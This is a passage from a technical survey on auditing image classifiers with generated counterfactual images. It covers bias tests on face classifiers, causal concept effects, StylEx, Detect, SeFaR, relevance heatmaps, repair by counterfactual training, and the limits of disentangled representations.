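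A stronger positive check is to train a classifier on one known feature and see whether the method finds it. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, using a diffusion model that can vary seven properties of skin lesions. Their first attempt failed for one property, a blue-whitish veil, because the control was faulty. Hardly any images showed a veil, so the "high" and "low" training groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels.

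They then built new controls for four of the properties from pairs of images that differed in one property and matched closely on the other six. The method identified the right property in all 16 of these classifiers, and TCAV did so in 11. The same model had supplied the labels for both the controls and the generator, which could have made success too easy. With labels from a second model, the method passed all 12 tests on three properties, but there were too few matching pairs to test the fourth.

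Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which should have taught them nothing about melanoma. Their responses to the edits were still statistically significant. A tester should therefore compare the size of an effect with the effects found in such null classifiers, rather than rely on significance alone.

### Testing face classifiers for bias

Many bias tests check whether a classifier would treat the same person differently if one property changed. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) asked this about a smile classifier. On real CelebA photographs, the classifier wrongly detected a smile in 19.0 percent of the unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3 percent of those without. The difference could be due to the make-up or to anything that tends to accompany it.

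To find out, they trained a GAN on the photographs and an encoder to go with it. For each property, a linear classifier separated the latent codes of 800 faces with the property from those of 800 faces without it, which gave a direction $d$ in the latent space. Their score sensitivity is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\right],$$

where $G$ is the generator. This is a close relative of the decoder-only CaCE, with a step in latent space in place of an on-off switch. They also counted changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from changes the other way, so that the two couldn't cancel out.

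Several edits changed the classifier's prediction even though the mouth looked the same. But the make-up direction also altered hair, and sometimes added or removed a beard. A large $S$ can therefore mean that the classifier relies on make-up or on something else that changed with it. Denton and colleagues judged the images themselves and proposed asking a larger group of people what had changed.

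*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) is one such study. Earlier research on photographs of members of parliament had found that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, but skin colour correlated with hair length in those photographs.

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers reduced this side effect by making the direction for each property perpendicular to the directions the linear models had found for the others.

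Five people then rated each property of each face, and the researchers used these ratings in place of the generator's settings. After removing children, ambiguous faces and obvious fakes, they had 5,335 images. To correct for the remaining side effects, they fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's error $e$ from all the rated properties $x_j$. In its simplest form, this is

$$e = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \text{noise}.$$

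The coefficient $\beta_j$ gives the effect of property $j$ if the linear form fits reasonably well, the regression leaves out no relevant property, and it includes nothing that $x_j$ influences.

The researchers tested two classifiers of their own, and both made more errors on dark-skinned women in the parliament photographs. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, but hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all mattered. This suggests adding training images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, not just more images of dark-skinned women.

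The result may not apply to the commercial systems, which Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test. Whatever the cause, dark-skinned women still received more wrong labels in the parliament photographs. The regression also left out at least one property, earrings, which nobody had rated. The generator tended to add them when it made a dark-skinned man look female, which may have made these faces easier to classify.

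Other classifiers do seem to rely on skin colour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), pale skin was the strongest positive influence on an attractiveness classifier.

### When glasses make a face look older

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a person is over 50. Adding glasses to a face raises the classifier's score from 0.30 to 0.60, but the edited face also looks older to people. Whether this increase measures reliance on glasses depends on why the face looks older.

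If only the glasses changed, and people simply associate glasses with age, the full 0.30 is the effect of glasses. The classifier may have learned the same association, but the image has no other change to correct for.

The generator may instead have added wrinkles along with the glasses, because people with glasses were older in its training photographs. Glasses don't cause wrinkles, so the 0.30 increase then mixes two effects. Generating one image with only glasses and another with only wrinkles can separate them. If the first scores 0.35 and the second 0.52, glasses add 0.05, wrinkles add 0.22, and the remaining 0.03 appears only when both are present. The sets of eight faces by Balakrishnan and colleagues use the same approach.

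Reliance is hardest to measure when changing one feature also changes another. Make-up, for example, can alter the apparent shape of the eyebrows and nose. The direct effect of make-up on the classifier's label is measured with these features fixed, and the total effect with them free to change. Bjøru and colleagues compute both by adding a causal model of which features influence which. For young women without make-up whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding make-up changed the label with a probability of 0.353 when the other features stayed the same, and 0.410 when the eyebrows and nose could change as well.

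The figure of 0.353 measures reliance as the change in output when everything else is held fixed. The higher figure better estimates what would happen if these women put on make-up. Both are valid, but a tester has to say which one a result refers to. The third condition of the regression matters here because including eyebrow shape would remove part of make-up's total effect.

The accuracy of the total effect depends on the causal model. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help decide the direction of each influence, and they concede that some of the links, such as one from gender to smiling, may not be causal. In their model of age, being older makes glasses and grey hair more likely, but adding glasses does not change a person's age. Under this model, glasses changed the classifier's prediction from "young" to "old" for 0.2 percent of people, and grey hair did so for 31.8 percent.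 The pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have inflated the second figure.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating the data themselves. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal model of, for example, job applicants, and a language model that writes a CV from each applicant's properties. When the researchers change one property, the properties that depend on it change too, and the language model writes a new CV with all other settings the same. The resulting change in any classifier's output shows the total effect of that property, and the researchers can check explanation methods against it. Even the best methods left much room for improvement. The effects are exact only for the artificial data, and real applicants may differ.

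Sometimes only the order of the effects matters, for example when deciding which feature to investigate first. *TimeSAE* (2026), which applies CaCE to models of time series, proves that approximate edits preserve this order if their errors are small enough. If each estimate is off by at most 0.05, two effects that differ by more than 0.10 will stay in the correct order. By that standard, the decoder-only estimates for the bars would rank colour correctly against most other features, but the encoder-based estimate of 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39 would not.

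## Discovering influential features without naming them first

To measure a causal concept effect, a tester has to name the feature first. That works for glasses or blonde hair, but few people would have thought of checking chest X-rays for a metal token at the edge of the image. Alternatively, the tester can use a generative model to produce pairs of images that the classifier treats differently, look at what changed, and name the feature afterwards.

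### A VAE built around the classifier

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, split a VAE's latent code into two parts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Training pushes the features that influence the classifier into $\alpha$ and leaves $\beta$ for everything else the decoder needs to draw a realistic image. The classifier itself stays fixed. If $g$ is the decoder, $X$ a real image and $Y$ the classifier's label for the generated image $g(\alpha,\beta)$, training maximises

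$$I(\alpha;Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big).$$

The first term is the mutual information between $\alpha$ and the label,

$$I(\alpha;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(Y|\alpha)\,\|\,p(Y)\right)\right].$$

Here $p(Y|\alpha)$ is the classifier's average output over many images with the same $\alpha$ and different $\beta$, and $p(Y)$ is its average output over all generated images. Suppose the classifier sorts digits into 3s and 8s, and half of the generated images fall into each class. If $\alpha$ has no influence, the two averages are identical and the term is zero. If half of the values of $\alpha$ give an average score of 0.9 for "3" and the other half give 0.9 for "8", the term is 0.37. Its maximum is $\log 2$, or 0.69, which it reaches when $\alpha$ alone determines the label. The same maximum applies to the whole code, so the more $\alpha$ accounts for,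 the less remains for $\beta$.

The second term, $D$, is higher when the generated images resemble the real ones. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the ELBO, the training objective of an ordinary VAE, as $D$. Without $D$, the decoder could raise the first term by drawing faint pixel patterns that happen to change the label. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between influence and realism.

They call the influence causal because the program draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independently. Features in photographs can be correlated, as cars and bicycles are, but $\alpha$ can't be correlated with anything else in the code, so observing a value of $\alpha$ is equivalent to setting it.

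For a classifier of 3s and 8s, changing $\alpha$ turned one digit into the other, while changing the $\beta$ coordinates altered the handwriting style. This suggests that the classifier relies on what distinguishes the two digits, as it should. But because the most influential feature will often be the one that defines the class, finding a weaker, spurious feature requires more coordinates in $\alpha$, and the objective doesn't force each one to control a single feature.

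### StylEx

A VAE would be poorly suited to generating the photographs that most classifiers work with. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) uses StyleGAN instead. This GAN's generator first converts its random vector into several thousand numbers called style channels. Each style channel scales one channel of the image data inside a layer of the generator. Changing a single style channel often changes one visible property, such as eyebrow thickness.

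Their system, StylEx, trains a StyleGAN together with an encoder and keeps the classifier in the loop. The generator receives the classifier's output for the photograph as an extra input. The training loss has three main parts:

- The adversarial loss makes the images look real, as in any GAN.
- The reconstruction loss penalises differences between a photograph and the version that comes back from the encoder and generator.
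- The classifier loss is the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs on those two images.

The classifier no longer recognised most of the reconstructed teddy bears in the first section. A generator can produce a convincing picture and still omit the small details the classifier relies on. StylEx addresses this problem with a classifier loss, which directly penalises the generator for omitting those details.

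After training, a procedure called AttFind searches for the influential channels. To explain the class "dog", it takes images that the classifier labels "cat", changes each style channel in turn and measures how much the score for "dog" rises on average. It keeps the channel with the largest effect, removes the images whose score that channel raised enough, and repeats the search on the rest. Without this removal, the top ten channels might all affect the same easily changed images.

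For a classifier of cats and dogs, the method found channels that controlled features such as the shape of the pupils, the ears, and whether the mouth was open. For a classifier of perceived age, the features included glasses and eyebrow thickness.

Lang and colleagues ran two user studies to check whether people could see these changes. In one, participants watched animations of two features changing, then matched a new animation to one of the two. They usually chose correctly, and for most of the classifiers they did better than with features from an earlier StyleGAN method. In the other, participants described the change in a few words, and their descriptions of the same feature tended to agree.

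The studies show that people can recognise the features StylEx finds, which is necessary for any method of this kind. They don't show which features are a problem. The person looking at the images still has to judge, for example, that pointed ears are a fair reason to label an animal a cat but an open mouth is not a fair reason to label it a dog.

### Detect

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, hand this judgement to a vision-language model, a model that answers questions about images. Their tool, Detect, uses a StyleGAN trained separately from the classifier. For a classifier of glasses, it works like this:

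1. Generate a random face and record the classifier's logit for glasses.
2. Compute how sensitive the logit is to each style channel, using the gradient averaged over ten slightly noisy copies. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer of the generator and the top five in each fine layer.
3. Change one of these channels by a fixed step, in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence. If the logit changes by more than 40 percent, the channel counts as influential.
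4. Show the vision-language model the face before and after, with a map of the differences, and ask whether the relevant property changed. A majority vote over several faces decides whether the channel is relevant to the task.

The ranking in the second step saves time. Trying the generator's 9,088 channels one by one took about 140 seconds on average, while the gradient method took 6 seconds.

The vote determines what counts as a failure. Eyebrow height is irrelevant to whether someone wears glasses, so changing it should leave the output roughly the same. Detect reports a large change in the logit as a failure even if the label is still correct. If the channel controls the glasses, a new label may be correct, so Detect searches for the smallest step that changes the classifier's label, and the vision-language model relabels the resulting image. This avoids a weakness of the metamorphic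 tests described earlier, which rely on every alteration preserving the label.

The 40 percent threshold makes the test for irrelevant features quite strict for confident classifiers. If a logit falls from 10 to 6, the score for glasses stays above 0.997, so the classifier is still almost certain. This drop is evidence that the classifier relies on the feature, but it may never cause an error. For a logit of 1, a change of only 0.4 is enough to count.

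Changing one channel at a time also keeps the images close to their originals. Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, a search that blends the latent codes of images from different classes. On the glasses task, Detect took 1.3 seconds per test, compared with 97 for Mimicry, and its images had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.73, compared with 0.42. For a car detector, Mimicry got closer to the decision boundary than a simplified version of Detect did, so changing single channels is not always enough.

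### Two glasses classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

Chen and colleagues applied Detect to two classifiers trained on CelebA, using 88 random faces for each. One was a ResNet-50 with all its weights trained for the task. The other, SWAG ViT, was a vision transformer, a different architecture, and only its last two layers were trained on CelebA. To summarise the results, they use the relevance ratio,

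$$R = \frac{\text{relevant influential channels}}{\text{all influential channels}}.$$

The last row of the table makes the same calculation with altered images in place of channels.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy for glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Channels, relevant / spurious | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Altered images, relevant / spurious | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
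| Ratio by altered images | 0.79 | 0.33 |

Eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames influenced the ResNet, while the width of the face, lighting and exposure influenced the transformer. The difference of half a percentage point in their accuracy would not have revealed this.

The ratio is easy to misread because it counts channels without weighting them by their effect. A channel that barely passes the threshold on two faces counts as much as one that changes the label on fifty. If the generator spreads the appearance of glasses over ten channels and lighting over two, the ratio rises without any change in the classifier.

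It also leaves out channels that mattered for only one face, which removes 390 of the transformer's 450 channels and 142 of the ResNet's 236. Some of the transformer's remaining 60 channels must count as both relevant and spurious, because the totals for the two categories, 39 and 56, add up to 95. For at least 35 channels, the vision-language model's answers apparently differed between faces.

Counting altered images widens the gap between the classifiers, so the ranking is probably right. The values of 0.65 and 0.41 are less meaningful on their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that freezing most of the transformer limited how well it could adapt to the task, but the two classifiers also differ in architecture and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't explain the gap.

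### Starting from a requirement

Detect can only change features that its StyleGAN has learned to generate. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general image editor that follows written instructions, which allows much larger changes to a scene. Its tool, SeFaR, starts from a requirement in ordinary language, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car must not accelerate."

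The first half of the requirement is the precondition $\phi_x$, which concerns the image $x$. The second half is the postcondition $\phi_y$, which concerns the output of the network $N$. Let $\Delta(x,c)$ be the image after an edit to feature $c$. The network is robust if, for every image and every feature that is irrelevant to the precondition,

$$\big(\phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x))\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\phi_x(\Delta(x,c)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,c)))\big).$$

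A network that meets the requirement on the original image must also meet it on the edited one. If the edit removes the vehicle in front, the precondition is false and the requirement no longer applies, so accelerating would not be a failure.

The tester organises the irrelevant features in a tree. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, type into truck, bus and sedan, and colour into black, green and blue. An open slot at each branch leaves room for features nobody has listed. SeFaR then works down the tree in rounds:

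1. Take 100 images on which the network meets the requirement. Instruct a diffusion model to change one broad feature, such as the vehicle in front, and to leave the rest alone. Make ten versions of each image.
2. Run the network on the 1,000 edited images and collect the failures.
3. Ask a vision-language model to describe how each failing image differs from its original. Group descriptions with similar meanings, so that "blue" and "dark blue" count as one, and pick the most common groups.
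4. Add these features to the tree if they are new, edit the original images for each of them separately, and repeat.

In the driving case, the network predicted acceleration and steering from images generated by the CARLA simulator. SeFaR found that the network sometimes accelerated towards the vehicle in front if that vehicle's colour changed. Making the vehicle green caused failures in 39.7 percent of tests, making it blue in 11.3 percent, and turning it into a truck in 10.5 percent. Turning it into a green truck caused failures in 25.5 percent, fewer than making it green alone. The analysis also identified teal, which was not in the original tree.

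The repeated rounds are essential because a feature can be common among the failures just because the editor often produces it. Blue appeared in 69 percent of the image pairs in one grouping, but when SeFaR only turned vehicles blue, about one test in nine failed. The failure rate from targeted edits is a better measure of the classifier's reliance on a feature than the feature's frequency among failures.

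Changing the background had much larger effects. One rule required the car to accelerate when its lane had a green light and no vehicle was close ahead. It failed in 63.7 percent of tests after the background changed. A rule against steering left from the leftmost lane failed in 90.3 percent.

Some of these failures could be false, because the edit may have hidden the traffic light or altered the lane. According to a separate classifier, 84.3 percent of the images for the green-light rule still met the precondition. Even if all the other images had counted as failures, 48 percent of the tests would still be genuine failures. Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples and concluded that the classifier underestimated how many images met the precondition.

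Finding which background features mattered was harder. For the leftmost-lane rule, changing the lighting alone caused failures in 29.1 percent of tests, changing a traffic-light pole in 26.7 percent, and changing both in 51.3 percent. That leaves much of the 90.3 percent unexplained. A new traffic-light pole might also well suggest an intersection, where the rule doesn't apply. The network had learned from simulated streets, so a general change in the image's appearance might contribute too. Having the editor reproduce the image unchanged would test this.

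The Mars case tested whether a network that marks the type of terrain in NASA rover photographs could detect big rocks. Adding a dust storm, which the available photographs did not include, caused failures in 2.4 percent of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused none. A vision-language model still found the rocks in 99.7 percent of the edited images, so the dust had rarely hidden them completely.

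### Heatmaps

An older way to look for unknown features is to ask which parts of an image contributed to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, it receives the share

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Each input pixel ends up with a relevance value, and the values add up to the original score. Displayed in colour, they form a heatmap. The SpRAy method computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. If the heatmaps in a group all have bright spots in the same corner, the classifier may be relying on a watermark there.

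A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but often not what it is. When Chen and colleagues ran SpRAy on a glasses classifier, the heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the area around the eyes. This could mean that the classifier relied on the glasses, on the style of the frames or on the eyebrows. An image pair in which only the eyebrows move removes some of that ambiguity. Heatmaps are also poor at showing reliance on size, on overall colour or on the absence of something, as Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues.)

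Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on classifiers with known spurious features. SpRAy had to identify which images had the spurious feature. Each training set and its validation set totaled 1,000 images, and in the hardest version the feature agreed with the label in 98 percent of them.

The method grouped images almost perfectly when they were artificial images of squares and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. On photographs of faces with a watermark that was usually bolder for smiling people, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it put in the bold-watermark group belonged there. It found no usable groups when the task was to detect blonde hair and the spurious feature was gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by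 hand on a plot, and they already knew what they were looking for.

Some of these misses were still useful. On images of tissue, SpRAy grouped the pictures by a black bar that appeared only in one class, and on the blonde-hair photographs it often grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender had not planted either feature, and both may have been real shortcuts. Heatmaps are therefore still an easy way to find candidate shortcuts, particularly marks in a fixed place. The study didn't include StylEx, Detect or SeFaR, so we don't know how many of the planted features they would have found.

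### Repair by training on generated counterexamples

The images that expose a spurious feature can also be used as training data. Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of their ResNet on a mixture of 80 percent CelebA photographs and 20 percent images from Detect. The network's accuracy stayed at 99.7 percent on ordinary photographs and rose from 93.5 to 100 percent on generated images held back from training.

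This shows that the classifier learned to handle images of that kind. But the same generator produced the test images, the same vision-language model labeled them, and Detect chose them because they were difficult for the old classifier. A fairer test would run Detect again on the new classifier and check whether the relevance ratio improved.

Bender and colleagues test repaired classifiers on real images in which the spurious correlation no longer holds. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works in a loop. A diffusion model changes each training image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If the classifier relies on gender to detect blonde hair, for example, the diffusion model may turn a blonde woman into a blonde man to change the prediction to "not blonde". The teacher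 sees that the hair is still blonde, so the image is added to the training set with the label "blonde". Once the training set contains enough such images, gender no longer predicts the label.

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, such as blonde men and blonde women. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find a direction in the network's activations that represents the spurious feature, as TCAV does. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and spurious feature.

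| Task (spurious feature) | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blonde hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

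The follicles are the most realistic case because the correlation between their size and stage is natural. A follicle's stage depends on its layers of cells, but more mature follicles also tend to be larger, and the classifier had learned to use size. Before the repair, the generator changed the label by resizing the follicle, but afterwards it had to change the cells inside.

CFKD has an advantage when some groups are tiny. In the first four tasks, the two rare groups had only eight training images each, so DFR had almost no data from them to use. CFKD makes new images for these groups, and it worked even when the groups were empty. But it isn't reliable everywhere. On a second version of the tissue data, it left average accuracy at 75.4 percent and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent, while DFR raised average accuracy to 81.8 percent.

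The methods also received different kinds of help in the comparison. The other four were given the correct group labels, which a developer rarely has. CFKD's teacher was a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a developer who had such a classifier could use it directly. The table therefore shows what CFKD might achieve with a very good human expert. Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher on an easier version of the squares, and the classifier improved. With a teacher that answered at random, it did no better than chance. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

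The generator matters as much as the teacher. When CFKD used a different diffusion method, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1 percent because the generated images did not change the background in a useful way.

### Faster generators

The diffusion method behind these results needs about 50 seconds per image, so making four images for each of 1,000 originals takes more than two days. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) avoids the slow search by taking the code that a pretrained model such as CLIP computes for an image, moving it along one direction, and turning the result back into a picture with a diffusion decoder. This produced 64 images of squares or 12 faces per second. The slower method still gave somewhat better repairs, closing 88.8 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy on the squares, compared with 82.6 percent for the faster one.

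A later version can also search for unknown features. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) start with a public list of 6,144 directions in CLIP's code. They fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs to find the few directions that seem to influence them, then edit images along each one. A direction counts as influential only if the classifier itself changes its label on the edited image and CLIP detects a change in the intended property.

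They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. The top directions included graffiti, a shortcut that other researchers had already reported, and a new one automatically named "tracks". The image pairs showed that this name was misleading. The classifier responded to a central view down a track receding into the distance, and rails elsewhere in the picture made no difference. Retraining on images edited along this direction raised the average accuracy over the groups with and without this feature from 96.4 to 97.2 percent.

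## What an edited image can and cannot prove about a classifier

When adding glasses raised a face's "over 50" score from 0.30 to 0.60 in the earlier example, it seemed to follow that the classifier relied on glasses. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) states the rule behind this conclusion: if one feature changes, all others stay constant and the prediction changes, then that feature had a causal influence on the outcome. The rule is sound, but with generated images a tester rarely knows that its conditions hold. In full, the argument goes as follows:

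1. The edited image is one that the classifier could meet in use.
2. The edit changed only the named feature.
3. The output moved because of that edit and not because of artefacts of the generator.
4. The tested images represent those that the classifier will meet in use.
5. The classifier therefore relies on the feature to the measured degree.

### Could the classifier meet this image?

Most researchers want edited images to look real, because a network's response to a face with one and a half pairs of glasses may have little to do with its response to ordinary faces. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They argue that an audit examines how the classifier decides, and that a very realistic image can obscure the evidence that changed the decision.

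If a classifier's score changes when only the glasses in an image are changed, the classifier relies on glasses for that image, however odd the edited image looks. But showing whether this reliance will cause errors in use requires images that could occur there.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, raise a related problem. A search that turns an 8 into a 6 usually stops as soon as the classifier outputs "6", when the picture may still lack the key features of a real 6. They consider such images uninformative, so their method continues until the picture is a typical 6, which better shows what distinguishes the two digits. But a tester looking for faults should keep the earlier picture. If people still read it as an 8, the classifier has made a mistake, whereas labelling the typical 6 as "6" is correct.

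### Did only the named feature change?

Image editors often change more than a tester asks for. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), every edit that removed the background from a set of car pictures also repainted a second object in that background. Researchers who use a VAE hope that disentanglement will prevent this. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) defines a disentangled code as one in which each coordinate is sensitive to changes in a single feature and relatively insensitive to changes in the others.

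The β-VAE is an ordinary VAE with one extra number in its training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this objective is the ELBO. A larger $\beta$ increases the penalty for storing information in the code. Moving a coordinate's mean from 0 to 3 adds 4.5 to the penalty in an ordinary VAE and 45 when $\beta = 10$. Burgess and colleagues trained both kinds of model on pictures of a blob that differed only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two.

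Their explanation is that a model with little room in its code stores whatever improves the reconstruction most. For simple white shapes, a model whose code was limited to 3.1 nats (about 4.5 bits) reproduced only the position. It also reproduced size by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Some features are therefore worth encoding more precisely than others. The encoder sets the precision of each coordinate separately, so giving each feature its own coordinate is efficient.

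This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment with the white shapes doesn't show that a VAE would separate the features. The researchers supplied the true features, so the experiment shows only the order in which they are worth storing. Horizontal and vertical position also received equal shares, so the argument gives no reason to prefer these two directions to the two diagonals. A high $\beta$ also makes reconstructions worse, although Burgess and colleagues reduce this problem by gradually allowing more information during training.

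### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that $z_1$ controls the age of a face and $z_2$ the thickness of its glasses frames, and that both are independent standard normal variables. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new coordinates each have mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so they too are independent standard normal variables. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same faces with the same probabilities. But raising $z_1'$ by 1 raises both age and frame thickness by 0.71.

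A tester who sees the frames thicken might name this coordinate "frames". If the classifier's logit rises by 2 for each unit of age and ignores frames, the tester will measure a rise of 1.4 and attribute it to the frames. More training images won't help, because the two models fit any collection of faces equally well.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem is general. Take any two or more independent features whose joint distribution has a density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ that leave the distribution unchanged and still mix everything, in the sense that

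$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. To construct one, they convert each coordinate to a standard normal variable, apply a rotation or reflection that mixes all the coordinates, and convert back. A method that sees only images can't tell the original features from the mixed ones, so a code that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other.

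The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images have structure, and a training method may favour the right solution, as Burgess and colleagues suggest for the β-VAE. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven sets of mostly computer-generated images and 50 random seeds. The method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (such as the value of $\beta$) together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest.

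Without labels, neither the reconstruction error nor the ELBO was a reliable guide to which models changed one feature at a time. Settings that had worked on one labelled dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3 percent of trials. A tester therefore can't assume that a β-VAE with a good training loss changes one feature at a time, and has to check it on images with known features.

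### What labels, groups and pairs add

The simplest remedy is to give the decoder a label for the feature, as a conditional VAE does, but turning on the label for glasses may still add wrinkles.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time a picture was taken, can help recover the true coordinates even if it isn't the feature itself. Suppose the faces come from two places. In the first, age and frame thickness both have variance 1. In the second, age still has variance 1, but frame thickness has variance 4. The rotation above still leaves the first group unchanged, but in the second it produces a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ between the rotated coordinates. A model that requires independent coordinates within every group can therefore rule out the rotation. With enough groups that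 differ in this way, the model can recover the true coordinates up to their order and a rescaling of each one.

The result assumes that the features are independent within each group. Age and glasses are probably correlated in any group of people, so this is a strong assumption for faces.

Pairs of images can replace the groups. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs that share some features and differ in others, such as two nearby frames of a video. If two faces differ only in age, one coordinate of the true code changes, but both coordinates of the rotated code do. The method encodes both images, finds the coordinates on which the two codes are closest and averages them, so that both images have the same value on each shared coordinate. In theory, it is enough to know how many features changed, not which ones. The proof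 assumes unlimited data and independent features, but the method also worked reliably on finite datasets, including one of real photographs of a robot arm.

Pairs of images that share a feature can be easy to collect. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) points out that it is easier to collect pictures of different people in the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. The method in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019) needs only a yes-or-no label for whether two images are similar in the relevant respect.

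A tester can measure how much information leaks from one part of a code into another, whatever the method. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, split the code of a brain scan into a part that healthy and diseased brains share and a part specific to tumours. They trained a simple classifier to detect tumours from the shared part alone. If the separation were perfect, the classifier would be right 50 percent of the time. It was right 58 percent of the time for their own method and 65 to 68 percent for three earlier ones.

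For an edit to one region, another check is to compare the pixel values outside it. If $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) measures

$$\frac{\|(1-M)\odot(x_{\text{edit}} - x)\|_1}{\|1-M\|_1}.$$

A low value rules out large changes outside the edited region, but not wrinkles added inside it along with the glasses. A slight shift of the whole image raises the value without changing any feature that matters.

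### Did the generator move the output?

Comparing the edited image with an unedited reconstruction corrects for blur only if the blur and the edit affect the output independently. Suppose a classifier gives a sharp photograph of a cat a score of 0.99 and its blurred reconstruction a score of 0.60, and replacing the grass with sand in the reconstruction lowers its score to 0.40. The edit caused that drop of 0.20, but it may have done so only because the blur had removed the texture of the fur and left the background as the best evidence, so the same edit to the sharp photograph might not change its score.

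Better reconstructions solve this problem, but subtracting a baseline doesn't. On healthy brain scans, He and Gori measured how much reconstructions differed visually from the originals, using a perceptual distance based on a neural network. The distance was about 0.16 for two VAE-based methods and 0.004 for a StyleGAN2 whose inner layers they also adjusted.

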